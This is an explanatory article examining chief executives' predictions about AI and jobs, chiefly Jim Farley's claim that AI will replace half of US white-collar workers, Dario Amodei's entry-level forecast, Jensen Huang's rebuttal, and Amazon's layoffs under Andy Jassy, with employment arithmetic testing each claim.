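# Jim Farley's warning about white-collar jobs and other chief executives' predictions about AI

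## What Jim Farley said about white-collar jobs

In June 2025 Jim Farley, who has run Ford Motor Company since 2020, said that artificial intelligence would replace half of all white-collar workers in the United States. White-collar jobs are office or professional jobs that deal mostly with information, in fields such as finance, law, programming, administration and customer support. Within about a month of his remark, four other chief executives also spoke about AI and jobs: Dario Amodei of the AI company Anthropic, Andy Jassy of Amazon, Marc Benioff of the business software company Salesforce and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Press reports tended to treat such statements as a single warning. TechRadar's *AI will leave a lot of white-collar people behind*, for instance, listed Amazon and Anthropic as agreeing with Farley, although Jassy had written only about Amazon's own office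 staff and Amodei had spoken of entry-level jobs.

### The statement at Aspen

Farley made the remark on 27 June 2025 in an on-stage interview with the biographer Walter Isaacson at the Aspen Ideas Festival. The Aspen Institute, a nonprofit that hosts debates on public affairs, holds the festival every year. The programme of the Aspen Ideas Festival (2025) lists the session as "Ford's CEO on the Essential Economy and Its Untapped Potential". Ford was a partner of the festival and supplied an exhibit, test drives and courtesy cars.

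*Ford CEO Jim Farley warns AI will wipe out half of white-collar* (Ma, 2025) quotes the remark by Farley that made the news: "Artificial intelligence is gonna replace literally half of all white-collar workers in the ..." Ford Authority (2025), a news site about Ford, transcribed it slightly differently ("half – literally half"), but the claim is the same.

Farley's claim is very large, and he stressed the proportion without saying where it came from. "All white-collar workers" includes senior lawyers as well as trainees, so his forecast is much broader than Amodei's. Read strictly, "replace" means that a job ends because AI does its work, which is a stronger claim than saying that the job will change. Farley was talking about the whole country, so his statement doesn't show what Ford itself planned.

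Farley also gave no date. TechSpot wrote that the workers could lose their jobs "in the coming years", but that phrase is the site's own, and the same article noted that Farley did not elaborate. Employment figures can show whether the country is moving in the direction he described, and how fast. But they cannot prove his forecast wrong, because without a deadline he could always say the change is still coming.

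Ma's article went a step further and summarised the prediction as a halving of the number of white-collar jobs, whereas Farley spoke of workers. If AI replaces an accountant and another firm creates an office job the next month, a worker has lost a position but the national number of jobs is unchanged.

### Tasks, jobs, headcount and unemployment

Much of the confusion about these predictions comes from conflating tasks, jobs, headcount and the unemployment rate. A task is a piece of work, such as checking an invoice. A job is the set of tasks that an employer pays one person to do. Headcount is the number of people on a company's payroll, and the unemployment rate is the share of the whole labour force that is out of work.

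Suppose an insurer employs 100 claims clerks and an AI system takes over half of their tasks. The insurer could dismiss 50 clerks, keep all 100 and handle more claims, or stop filling vacancies. If it stopped filling vacancies, its headcount would shrink over several years without dismissals, and the people affected would be applicants who never got an offer. AI's share of the work is 50% in each case, but the number of jobs lost ranges from none to 50, depending on demand for insurance and the insurer's choices as well as the technology.

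An example from Ford shows that AI can reduce the time a job's work takes without eliminating the job. Lichtenberg (2026), in *This Ford sculptor has carved cars out of clay for 40 years*, reported that AI and virtual reality had cut one sculptor's work time in half, but the sculptor still had the job.

Job losses do not necessarily raise the unemployment rate, which counts people who have no job and are looking for one, as a share of everyone working or looking. A dismissed clerk who soon starts as an electrician's apprentice barely affects it, and one who retires is no longer counted. The US rate was 4.1% in June 2025, the month of the Aspen talk. Amodei forecast where it might go, but Farley's sentence contains no such forecast. Half of white-collar workers could in principle lose their current jobs over a few decades without any lasting rise in unemployment, provided that other work appeared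 quickly enough.

### The argument for the essential economy

Farley had come to Aspen to talk about a different group of workers, those in the "essential economy", his term for the industries that move, build or fix things. Ford estimates that these industries employ 95 million people in 3 million businesses, across construction, manufacturing, services, energy and logistics. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Ford CEO on his ‘epiphany’*, traced Farley's campaign for these workers to the strike by the United Auto Workers (UAW), the main union at Ford, when he learned that some young factory workers needed three jobs to get by. At Aspen Farley also showed a picture of his grandfather, an early hourly employee of Ford, and Farley (2025), in *The Essential Economy’s Productivity Gap Should Worry Us All*, recalled paying for business school by working in a classic-car restoration shop.

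Farley made his prediction about AI at the end of a complaint about schools. He said American education concentrates on four-year college, while entry-level hiring at technology companies has fallen by half since 2019, and he asked whether that was where parents wanted all their children to go. According to The Autopian's *Ford CEO Says Blue-Collar Workers ‘Safe’*, he went straight from the prediction to jobs that AI would not replace, such as putting up a power line, building a factory or laying a water system. So the forecast was part of his case for training more electricians and welders. He wanted quicker building permits, more money for vocational training and a national service scheme for the essential economy, modelled on the AmeriCorps volunteer programme.

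This purpose helps to explain why Farley gave a round number with no supporting detail. A speaker who wants to persuade parents that college is no longer the safe choice has little need of a careful estimate. In a LinkedIn post from the same month, which The Autopian quotes at length, he wrote that AI and other new technologies had brought "huge opportunities to white-collar workers", and complained that manual workers had missed out. Yet in the speech he predicted that AI would eliminate half of white-collar jobs. Both could be true, since a technology may help people for a while before it replaces them, but the two statements do not seem to come from one worked-out forecast.

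Farley named no source for the 50% fall in technology hiring. Even if the figure is right, the period it covers starts more than three years before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, so AI cannot account for all of the decline. Technology companies also provide only a small part of white-collar work.

The labour shortage figures are easier to trace, at least back to Farley. Ma reported his estimates as 600,000 missing workers in factories and nearly half a million in construction. Fortune (2026) found the same figures in the June LinkedIn post. According to The Autopian, the post also put the shortage of auto mechanics at 400,000. The productivity comparison has firmer backing. Mathews (2025), in *Ford CEO says new technologies like AI are leaving many workers behind*, reported that Farley cited the Aspen Institute, his host that day, for the claim that white-collar productivity had risen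 28% while productivity in the essential economy had fallen. The LinkedIn post dates the rise from 2017.

Farley drew on first-hand knowledge when he told Isaacson that robots could do perhaps 10% of Ford's operations, and perhaps 20% with humanoid robots, "but it's not going to be 80%". He described a worker at a German plant who used a bicycle tyre and a wheel with a wooden slat to close the tailgate of a truck that had got stuck on the line, the kind of improvisation he thinks robots cannot manage. He offered no comparable estimate or reasoning for Ford's finance or engineering offices, where his forecast about white-collar workers would apply.

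The three shortages also total only about 1.5 million workers, while half of the country's white-collar workers would be tens of millions of people. If the forecast came true within a decade or so, the trades could take in only a small fraction of those who lost their jobs, and the newcomers would probably push down wages there. The Autopian raised the opposite problem for the near term. With unemployment low and the government restricting immigration, it was unclear who would fill the open jobs.

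The same article noted that Ford stands to gain, because people in the trades tend to drive Ford trucks. That is no reason to think Farley is insincere, and people with no commercial interest in vocational training also support it. Ma (2025), in *Larry Summers praises Ford CEO Jim Farley's concept of the essential economy*, reported that Summers, a former Treasury secretary, liked the concept because it covers moving and fixing things as well as making them. His endorsement of the concept does not support Farley's figure of one half.

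### What Farley has said since

Fortune (2025) reported in September 2025 that Farley saw junior programming and clerical jobs as being at high risk. The article also quoted his broader statement from Aspen.

Farley was much less sure about AI's effect on manual workers. He told Bloomberg TV in October 2025 that he hoped AI would help them, but that "it's hard to say that today", according to *Ford CEO Jim Farley hopes AI will help blue-collar workers* (Paoli, 2025). Farley said that data centres would need electricians and plumbers, but that earlier automation had taken jobs out of the essential economy. Paoli also cited a study by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, which found that blue-collar workers used AI for about 4% of their hours and saved 1% of their work. People in computer and mathematical jobs used it for 11.7% of their hours and saved 2.5%. These 2025 figures predate great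 improvements in the tools, but they suggest that even the heaviest users were saving far less than half of their work when Farley spoke.

By the autumn of 2026 the doubt about manual work had gone. On 30 September, at Ford's event for the essential economy, Farley told reporters that most jobs in the trades would be "both using AI and also protected from it". *Ford CEO sees blue-collar workers using AI as a ‘companion’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes Ford's 10,000 or more skilled-trades workers as moving from maintaining conveyors to repairing robots and other automated equipment. A Chinese report of the same remarks, *福特CEO法利：AI将成为蓝领工人的“搭档”，帮其更快掌握技能* (IT之家, 2026), includes an example from the repair shop. Removing the engine from a Super Duty pickup can take two days, and many good dealership technicians have never done it, so Ford has AI talk them through the steps.

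Farley's message for office workers was harsher. He said the jobs of people who do spreadsheets in finance, work in a call centre or program at entry level are "definitely going to be changed and eliminated", at least in the "first inning" of AI.

This claim is narrower than the one Farley made at Aspen. He named three kinds of work where he had once said "all white-collar workers", and he gave no proportion. He also put "changed" next to "eliminated", which leaves open how many of these jobs would end. (IT之家 translated the phrase to mean that the jobs will change and some will disappear, a milder reading than the English requires.) But calling this the first inning suggests that he expects more to come. He could believe that these three groups will go soon and that half of all white-collar workers will eventually follow, and he did not withdraw the larger figure in his 2026 remarks. Still,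 the narrower claim can be tested with data on particular occupations, and it is probably closer to what Farley would defend if pressed.

### Ford's own employees

Ford's employment figures show no sign so far that the company is acting on the Aspen forecast. It employed about 171,000 people worldwide at the end of 2024 and about 169,000 at the end of 2025, and the drop came outside the United States. Its US workforce, excluding its lending arm, Ford Credit, was about 87,000 on both dates.

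Ford's year-end count does not separate salaried from hourly staff, but subtracting union members gives a rough estimate. Morningstar's *Ford Motor Co*, a company profile whose worldwide employee total matches Ford's 2024 count, lists about 56,500 UAW members. Ford had about 56,300 at the end of 2025. That leaves between 30,000 and 31,000 American employees outside the union in each year, presumably most of them salaried. Ford rounds its totals to the nearest thousand, so these figures could miss a cut of a few hundred jobs, and they cover only the first six months after Farley spoke.

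*Ford realized AI wasn't capable of taking human jobs years ago* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported a better-known episode, in which Ford hired 350 veteran engineers over three years to train junior staff and reprogram AI tools that were not working well. The company called these engineers "gray beards" internally. Ford had serious quality problems at the time, and by mid-2024 recalls were costing it $4.8 billion a year. Charles Poon, Ford's vice president of vehicle hardware engineering, said that the company had given too little attention to what its most knowledgeable engineers knew, and that AI is only as good as the information used to train it. In June 2026 Ford ranked first among mainstream brands in J.D. Power's survey of initial quality, up from tenth a year earlier. Farley gave some credit to AI vision systems and more to "old-fashioned hard work".

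Some of the 350 had worked for Ford before, but others came from suppliers. Poon described a failure to use experience, not the dismissal of experienced people. These facts do not establish that Ford replaced its engineers with AI, regretted it and took them back. The hiring also began about two years before the Aspen talk, so it did not reflect a change of mind about the forecast.

The episode shows that Ford's quality tools needed expert engineers to correct them, and that the company was willing to pay for those experts while its chief executive was predicting the loss of half of all white-collar jobs. It is weaker evidence about the workers on Farley's later list. A company could easily need fewer entry-level programmers and spreadsheet clerks while hiring more engineers who have seen many vehicles through from design to production.

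## Dario Amodei's warning about entry-level jobs and Jensen Huang's disagreement

By 2026 Farley was naming entry-level programmers among the workers most at risk. Dario Amodei had made his own forecast about entry-level workers a month before Farley spoke at Aspen. Amodei founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, with other former OpenAI employees in 2021. Two weeks after his forecast appeared, Jensen Huang of Nvidia told reporters that he disagreed. Both men have since explained their reasoning at some length, and their explanations show where they disagree.

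### The forecast of May 2025

In an interview published on 28 May 2025, Amodei said that AI "could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs" and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. The wording is the reporters' paraphrase, but Amodei later repeated the claim about jobs in nearly the same terms in an essay he wrote.

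Amodei's forecast was narrower than Farley's, since it covered only entry-level jobs, and more tentative, since it used "could" rather than "gonna". It also had a date range, May 2026 to May 2030, which makes it easier to check than Farley's. But it is still hard to refute, because Amodei attached no probability to "could". The early end of the range has passed, and unemployment was 4.1% in August 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Situation August 2026* (2026), the same as in June 2025. That rules out the fastest version of the forecast but is little evidence about what will happen by 2030.

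Like Farley, Amodei wanted people to act differently. He told Axios that companies and the government should stop "sugar-coating" the risk, and he suggested a tax of perhaps 3% on the revenue from each use of an AI model.

### How many people the forecasts involve

Official statistics have no white-collar category, so the number of workers in Farley's half depends on which occupations count as white-collar. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, the federal agency that measures employment, put 43.8% of the 161.3 million people employed in 2024 in management, professional and related occupations. That is about 71 million people, and half of them would be about 35 million. Adding the 18.5%, or about 30 million, who worked in sales and office jobs brings the total to about 100 million and half of it to about 50 million. Neither total matches white-collar work exactly, since the professional group includes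 nurses and the sales group includes shop cashiers.

Amodei's unemployment figures are easier to convert into numbers of people. *US Jobless Rate Unexpectedly Falls to 4.1% in June* (Ferreira, 2025) gives a labour force of 170.4 million for June 2025, of whom 7.0 million were unemployed. With a labour force of that size, a 10% rate would mean 17.0 million unemployed, 10 million more than in June 2025, and a 20% rate would mean 34.1 million, or 27 million more.

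Losing entry-level office jobs alone could not raise unemployment this much. There is no official count of such jobs, but the number of young workers gives a rough guide. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, 14.3 million people aged 20 to 24 had jobs in 2025, and 26.3% of them, about 3.8 million, worked in management and professional occupations. If half of those 3.8 million became unemployed, the national rate would rise by about 1.1 percentage points. Even half of all workers in that age group, including waiters and warehouse staff, would be only 7.2 million people. Older people hold entry-level jobs too, but unemployment of 10% or more would almost certainly require heavy losses among experienced workers as well, or a general recession. Amodei's unemployment forecast is therefore separate from his forecast about entry-level jobs, and much larger.

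People who lose their jobs to AI need not stay unemployed for long. A dismissed clerk might become an electrician's apprentice, for example. The St. Louis Fed's *Flash Report* (2025) breaks changes in the unemployment rate into flows of people. In an average month of the year to June 2025, people who lost or left a job and started looking for another added 0.96 percentage points to the rate. That comes to nearly 20 million moves into unemployment over the year, with some people counted more than once. Yet the rate hardly changed, because other people found jobs or gave up looking.

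If AI replaced 50 million workers over 20 years, it would increase this flow by 2.5 million a year, or about an eighth. Over five years, the increase would be 10 million a year, or about half. The labour market might absorb the slower change, though unlike in ordinary turnover, the employer doesn't hire anyone to fill a job that AI has taken over.

Amodei described to Axios a possible future in which cancer is cured, the economy grows 10% a year and "20% of people" don't have jobs. He presumably meant an unemployment rate of 20%. Ferreira reports that 59.7% of the adult population was working in June 2025, so about 40% already had no job. Most of them were retired, studying or otherwise not looking for work, so they didn't count as unemployed.

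### Amodei's argument

The forecast assumes that AI can do the tasks that make up office work, that it is improving quickly, that it can substitute for human labour in general, and that workers will not be able to adjust in time. Axios described how employers might first stop opening new positions, then stop filling vacancies, and finally replace existing staff with AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

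Amodei made the argument most fully in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay that Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, dates to 26 January 2026. He begins with what normally happens when machines take over work, using the example of farming. Better ploughs made farmers more productive and raised their wages. Threshing machines then took over whole parts of the job, and farmers did more of what was left. Farm employment collapsed only when machines did nearly everything, falling from 90% of Americans 250 years ago to a few per cent now, and by then the workers could move to factories and later to offices.

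Amodei would "bet pretty strongly" against AI following this pattern. His evidence for the first two premises comes mainly from programming, where in two years models went from barely completing a line of code to writing almost all the code for some engineers, including some at Anthropic. This is good evidence about code, but it may be weaker evidence about legal or managerial work, much of which has no test as quick as running a program to see whether it works.

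Amodei supports his claim that AI is a general substitute by pointing out that junior jobs in finance, consulting and law call for similar abilities. If a machine could do only one of the three, graduates would switch to the other two, but AI is learning all of them at once. It would also be good at many of the new jobs that growth usually creates. People might keep working by doing what AI does badly, but developers look for those weaknesses and train the next model to overcome them. Amodei's example is the image generators that used to draw hands with the wrong number of fingers. Some gaps in office work will probably close more slowly, because a bad judgement about a client, unlike an extra finger, may take years to come to light.

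The claim about general substitution matters most for the long run. Amodei accepts that speed alone would make the transition more painful, but that employment could then recover. Employment may not recover if AI can also do the new jobs.

Amodei adds that AI seems to be matching mediocre workers before excellent ones, and he fears that people of lower intellectual ability could become a permanent "underclass". This does not quite explain his forecast about entry-level jobs, because a trainee lawyer may be very able but inexperienced.

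Amodei also answers several objections in the essay. He says he has already allowed for slow adoption by companies, since he expects AI capable of most jobs in much less than five years. He disagrees with Farley's advice about the trades, doubting that physical work is safe because he thinks AI will speed up the development of robots. He is less certain about work that benefits from a human touch.

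Economists object by citing comparative advantage, the principle that people can still gain by specialising in what they do least badly, even if AI does everything better. Amodei replies that if AI were thousands of times more productive, the small costs of dealing with humans could cancel that gain, and that wages might be very low even if they didn't. His reply assumes AI far more powerful than a firm would need to stop hiring junior analysts, so it supports his fear of lasting unemployment more than his five-year forecast. He also agreed that AI was probably not displacing workers yet.

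### The Jevons paradox and the warning of June 2026

On 5 May 2026 Amodei appeared in New York beside Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, and sounded more hopeful. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* that Amodei invoked the Jevons paradox. It is named after William Stanley Jevons, a nineteenth-century British economist who observed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal, because people found more uses for cheaper power. Similarly, if AI makes legal work cheaper, clients may buy so much more of it that firms need more lawyers.

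Amodei gave the example of a job in which AI does 90% of the work. People would then do the remaining 10%, which "kind of expands to be 100% of what people do", and would become ten times as productive. He also cited Amdahl's law, a principle from computing that the slowest part of a system limits the speed of the whole. Here the slowest part is the human share of the work, which becomes more valuable as the rest speeds up.

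Amodei had already used this example, with the same 90% and tenfold gain, in his January essay, though Lichtenberg presented the May remarks as a change of story. In the essay, he used it to illustrate the normal pattern, which he expected AI to break. In May he put more weight on that pattern, but he still warned that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies and might cause a "big disruption".

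A month later, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that there was a "decent possibility" that AI would cause "significant enduring job loss" whatever companies and governments did. He added in a footnote that the pace of the technology may overwhelm both the Jevons paradox and comparative advantage. He proposed incentives for employers to keep staff, payments to people who have to take lower-paid work and, if the demand for labour falls permanently, long-term support such as a universal basic income.

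This version is more cautious than the 2025 forecast because it gives no percentage or deadline, but it goes further in saying that the losses might last. Anthropic (2026), in a policy framework from the same month, plans for three scenarios, with unemployment of about 5%, about 10% and above all historical peaks, without saying how likely each is. The company writes that it can't forecast AI's abilities with confidence "even a few years from now", which is hard to reconcile with precise figures for a period of up to five years. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says AI is killing tasks not jobs*, wrote in July that Amodei had walked his prediction back. That is fair as a description of the numbers, but Amodei has not withdrawn the warning.

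### Huang's disagreement

Huang first responded on 11 June 2025, at a press briefing during the VivaTech trade show in Paris. Asked about the forecast, he said he disagreed with "almost everything" Amodei says. Nolan (2025), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says he disagrees with almost everything*, quotes three views Huang attributed to Amodei: that AI is "so scary that only they should do it", that it is so expensive that "nobody else should do it", and that it is so powerful that "everyone will lose their jobs". Huang said the last view explained why Anthropic thought it should be the only company building AI.

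Anthropic replied that Amodei had never claimed that only Anthropic could build safe AI. It said he had called for a national transparency standard that would apply to Anthropic as well, and that he stood by his concerns about entry-level jobs. Amodei was angrier, and by 1 August he was accusing Huang of an "outrageous lie", according to *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang* (Lichtenberg, 2025). Huang's summary was wrong about jobs, since Amodei's warning covered half of entry-level office jobs, not everyone's job. Huang's remarks about Anthropic's motives don't bear on any of the four premises either, because a company can have selfish reasons for making a correct forecast.

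Huang's economic argument is better. At the same briefing he said that some jobs would become obsolete and many others would appear, because "Whenever companies are more productive, they hire more people." That isn't always true, and farming is the obvious counterexample. But a month later, in Axios' *Behind the Curtain — Jensen vs. Dario* (2025), he explained the condition behind it, saying that Amodei would be "absolutely correct" if people had no new ideas and the work they do now were all that anyone would ever need. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Jensen Huang says AI isn’t likely to cause mass layoffs*, quotes a shorter version he gave to CNN, in which productivity eliminates jobs only "if the world runs out of ideas". Companies with ideas they can't yet afford to pursue will use the time AI saves to pursue them and hire people to do it.

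Huang also pointed out that the mechanisation of farming did not leave everybody without work. He was right, although most farm jobs did disappear, as Amodei said. This history counts against Amodei's premise that workers cannot adjust in time, but the move out of farming took generations, and Amodei's prediction covers one to five years.

Huang uses the argument from new ideas to challenge the premise that AI can replace workers generally, but it succeeds only if the new work needs people. A company with a hundred postponed projects might give all of them to AI agents. Huang seldom addresses this possibility directly. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, did not raise it when he answered Huang in the Axios article. He said only that AI companies had a duty to be open about the economic effects of their products.

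The premise of rapid improvement is hardly in dispute. Axios reported that both men expect AI to surpass human intelligence soon.

Huang became blunter in 2026. At Nvidia's GTC conference he called talk of AI reducing jobs "complete nonsense", according to TechRadar, and said that the number of software engineers was rising. In May, *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a ‘God complex’* (Ma, 2026) reported an interview in which he called the prediction that half of entry-level jobs would disappear "ridiculous". He worried that it would frighten students away from software engineering when the country needed more engineers. He also estimated that AI had created more than half a million jobs in a few years. Even if that estimate is right, it counts only jobs gained, and to answer Amodei he would need to subtract the jobs lost.

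Huang's remark at Stanford in April is less reassuring than it sounds. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying it was most likely that "most people will lose their job to somebody who uses AI". This is an objection to the idea that workers can't adjust, since anyone can learn to use the tools. But if one accountant with AI does the work of two, and the firm has no more work to offer, one of them still loses their job.

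In July Huang argued that a job has a purpose as well as tasks, and that the purpose remains when AI takes over some of the tasks. He was objecting to the first premise, since he denied that a system that can do the listed tasks can do the job. He used radiology as his example. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites a study which found that the number of practising radiologists grew by about 12% between 2010 and 2022.

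Hinton's forecast failed because radiologists also consult other doctors and carry out procedures, and because hospitals had long queues of patients. However, those figures end in 2022 and mostly describe a period of much weaker AI. They show that such predictions can be badly wrong, but not that a more general technology will have the same effect.

### How much output would have to grow

A simple formula helps to separate what the two men disagree about. Suppose AI takes over a share *s* of the work needed for each unit of output, and output grows by a fraction *g*. The human work needed, as a multiple of the old amount, is then

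(1 − *s*)(1 + *g*).

Employment holds steady when this equals 1, which happens when *g* = *s*/(1 − *s*). In the earlier example of the insurer with 100 claims clerks, AI did half the work, so *s* is 0.5 and *g* has to be 1, which means the insurer needs all 100 clerks only if it handles twice as many claims.

| AI's share of the work | Output needed to keep human work constant | Human work if output only doubles |
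|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times the old level | 180% of the old amount |
| 50% | 2 times | 100% |
| 90% | 10 times | 20% |
| 99% | 100 times | 2% |

In Amodei's example of 90% automation, workers could produce ten times as much as before. They would all keep their jobs only if customers also bought ten times as much. That is conceivable for software but very unlikely for tax returns, since a household files one a year however cheap filing becomes.

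Price connects the two. In a simple case where AI costs almost nothing, wages stay the same and prices fall in line with the human work required, 90% automation cuts the price to a tenth. If each 1% fall in price raises sales by about 1%, sales grow tenfold and employment is unchanged. If sales respond only half as strongly, they roughly triple, and about two-thirds of the human work disappears. If they respond more than one for one, employment rises, as the Jevons paradox describes. Ma reports that Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, expects employment to rise in law, accounting and consulting. Whether he is right depends on how strongly clients in each field respond to lower prices, which the example of coal doesn't show.

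Huang said that the demand for code was not fixed at a billion lines a day and that the world needed a trillion. If demand grew a thousandfold, people would have as much coding to do as before even if AI wrote 99.9% of the code. But the need for more software would create jobs only if customers paid for it, and Huang gave no evidence that they would pay for a thousand times as much.

Under the formula, an economy can also boom while mass unemployment develops, as Amodei describes. If output grew by 10% a year for five years, it would reach 1.6 times its old level. Total employment would then fall only if AI did more than about 38% of the work. If AI did 48%, and the labour force and working hours stayed the same, unemployment would be around 20%.

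The calculation assumes that *s* is fixed, although AI may take over the additional work too, as Amodei expects. It also omits new tasks, such as checking AI agents' work, which would favour Huang. It counts hours but not wages, and it doesn't show who does the work. A law firm could keep its total hours steady by hiring experienced lawyers and no trainees. The calculation also leaves out time. If AI took over half of a firm's work in two years but the firm's sales took ten years to double, it would need fewer people in the meantime, even if Huang were right in the end.

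## What Andy Jassy and Marc Benioff said about their own companies

Andy Jassy and Marc Benioff made claims about the companies they run, Amazon and Salesforce, whereas Farley, Amodei and Huang made predictions about millions of employers. Claims about one company should be easier to check, because the company knows how many people it employs, but its chief executive also decides that number. If Jassy predicts a smaller workforce and then dismisses thousands of people, his prediction comes true whether or not AI can do their work. A lower headcount would therefore not show that AI was the reason for the cuts.

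### Jassy's memo of June 2025

Jassy sent his memo to Amazon's employees on 17 June 2025, ten days before Farley spoke at Aspen, and Amazon published it the same day. Most of it describes how the company was using AI, from a shopping assistant to the placement of stock in warehouses. Amazon had built or was building more than 1,000 generative AI services and applications, and Jassy expected agents to take over much of the routine work.

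Jassy wrote that Amazon would need fewer people in some existing jobs and more in other types of jobs. He said it was "hard to know exactly where this nets out over time", but he expected that "in the next few years" efficiency gains from AI would reduce Amazon's total corporate workforce, which means its office employees, not its warehouse staff.

Jassy's hedge applies to the long run. He predicted that Amazon's total number of office jobs would fall over the next few years, but he didn't say by how much, so even a fall of 1% would make the prediction correct. Because he was writing about the total, Amazon would have to cut more office jobs than it added.

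*Amazon’s Jassy says AI will reduce company’s corporate ranks* (Day and Soper, 2025) fairly treated the memo as a forecast of a smaller corporate workforce, but Jassy also used it to tell employees to take AI training, experiment with the tools and work out how to get more done with "scrappier teams". He recalled the lean teams he had worked on when he joined Amazon in 1997. He had been trying to remove layers of management since the year before the memo, so he had a reason to shrink the workforce even without AI.

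### Amazon's job cuts

Amazon announced the first large cut four months later, on 28 October 2025. Beth Galetti, its head of human resources, told employees that the company would eliminate about 14,000 corporate roles. In January 2026 she announced about 16,000 more. GeekWire, a technology news site in Seattle, called the combined 30,000 the largest workforce reduction in Amazon's history. Galetti wrote that broad reductions every few months were "not our plan", and the rounds since have been far smaller.

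In July Amazon confirmed cuts in its artificial general intelligence unit but did not say how many (KIRO 7, *Amazon announces layoffs in artificial general intelligence group*, 2026). The round in early October affected fewer than 1,000 people, mostly in the division that runs the main shopping site (Sinkewicz, *Amazon to cut nearly 1,000 white-collar jobs across stores division*, 2026). Amazon cut about 250 jobs in devices and services later that month, and fewer than 1,000 others on 1 December (Human Resources Director, *Amazon job cuts hit HR, books and Kindle units in latest layoffs*, 2026).

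| Round | Corporate jobs cut | Share of 350,000 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | about 14,000 | 4.0% |
| January 2026 | about 16,000 | 4.6% |
| July 2026 | not disclosed | unknown |
| Early October 2026 | fewer than 1,000 | under 0.3% |
| Late October 2026 | about 250 | under 0.1% |
| December 2026 | fewer than 1,000 | under 0.3% |

Amazon's two large rounds of job cuts amounted to 8.6% of its corporate workforce, and the later rounds with known numbers bring the total to a little over 9% at most. Farley predicted that AI would replace half of the country's white-collar workers. Half of Amazon's office staff would be 175,000 people, nearly six times as many as the company cut in the two large rounds.

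These percentages are rough because Amazon last gave a public figure, 350,000, in early 2023. The two large rounds removed 9.4% of the total if the true number in October 2025 was 320,000, and 7.5% if it was 400,000.

Because the figure is old, it is also impossible to tell whether corporate headcount fell overall. In October 2025, Amazon described the 14,000 job cuts as an "overall reduction" after allowing for hiring in some areas, so it was then planning a net fall. But it also said it would keep hiring in "key strategic areas" in 2026. It gave most of the affected employees 90 days to look for another job inside the company, so some of the 30,000 may have stayed.

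Amazon's corporate headcount probably fell. To offset the two large rounds of layoffs, the company would have had to hire 30,000 office workers on top of replacing everyone who left voluntarily, which would be odd when it was trying to remove layers of management. But Amazon's total workforce is too large to confirm the drop. It was 1.57 million in January 2026, mostly warehouse and delivery staff, and ordinary changes in warehouse hiring could easily hide a loss of 30,000, which is less than 2% of the total.

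### Whether AI caused the cuts

On the day Amazon announced the cuts in October 2025, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Amazon will cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in AI push* (2025) described them as "driven in part" by the adoption of AI. But two days later Jassy told investors that the cuts were not really financially driven and "not even really AI-driven, not right now, at least", according to Axios' *Amazon CEO says layoffs aren't about AI* (2025). He attributed them to "culture", saying Amazon had grown so fast that it had ended up with many more people and layers.

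Shibu (2025), in *Amazon CEO Reveals the Real Reason Behind the Company’s 14,000 Job Cuts*, took this to mean that the dismissed employees hadn't fitted in, but the remarks she quotes don't support that. Jassy was talking about management layers, which he thought weakened the "ownership" of the people doing the actual work and slowed the company down. His statement about money is plausible in that Amazon wasn't in trouble, since its quarterly profit had just risen 38% to $21.2 billion. But a profitable company may still want to spend less on salaries, particularly when it is investing heavily in data centres.

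Galetti wrote that AI was letting companies innovate much faster, and that Amazon therefore had to be leaner. Her argument is about competition, so a manager might lose a job because Amazon wants quicker decisions, even if no AI system takes over the manager's work.

Whether AI caused Amazon's job cuts depends on what counts as a job lost to AI. If that includes jobs cut because AI changed Amazon's plans, or because the company moved money from salaries to AI projects, then AI very likely contributed. Galetti mentioned "shifting resources" to the company's biggest bets. But Farley spoke of AI replacing workers, and Jassy's memo predicted efficiency gains from using it. Both claims require AI to do work that people used to do, and Amazon has published no evidence that AI did the work of the 30,000.

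Amazon's October 2026 cuts included jobs in customer service, seller support and retail engineering, according to *Amazon confirms job cuts impacting hundreds of employees in retail unit* (Bishop, 2026). Jassy had written in the memo that Amazon had rebuilt its customer service chatbot with generative AI and given sellers AI tools for their product pages, so it is reasonable to suspect that AI replaced some of these workers. Replacement is a poor explanation for the July cuts, which affected people who were developing AI. In the week of the January cuts, Amazon also announced that it was closing its Amazon Go and Amazon Fresh shops and ending its palm-recognition service, which would have put the office staff who supported those businesses at risk regardless of AI.

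Schlosser (2026), in *Amazon lays off 121 workers across corporate and fulfillment jobs*, found that the 49 people who received notices at one building in Bellevue in August ranged from entry-level software engineers to a vice president in the legal department. A cut to management layers should fall mainly on managers, so this doesn't look much like one, though 49 people are too few to show what happened across the company.

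Amazon eliminated 27,000 corporate jobs in late 2022 and early 2023, about 7.7% of its 350,000. ChatGPT had just come out, and no AI system of that time could have done those people's work. Like other technology companies, Amazon had hired too many people during the pandemic. The cuts of 2025 and 2026 were only slightly larger, so their size alone is no sign that something new was happening.

Jassy's denial is not conclusive either. Ernie Tedeschi, a former chief economist at the White House Council of Economic Advisers, told Axios that companies are under pressure to show investors that they are adopting AI, which would lead them to exaggerate its role. But Amazon also has a reason to play down AI's role, because by January 2026 more than 1,200 of its employees had signed an open letter criticising its AI strategy and asking for a say in any AI-related layoffs. National counts of the reasons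 for layoffs have the same weakness, because they rely on the reasons employers choose to give. One such count, by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, did not list AI among the top three reasons for the first nine months of 2025.

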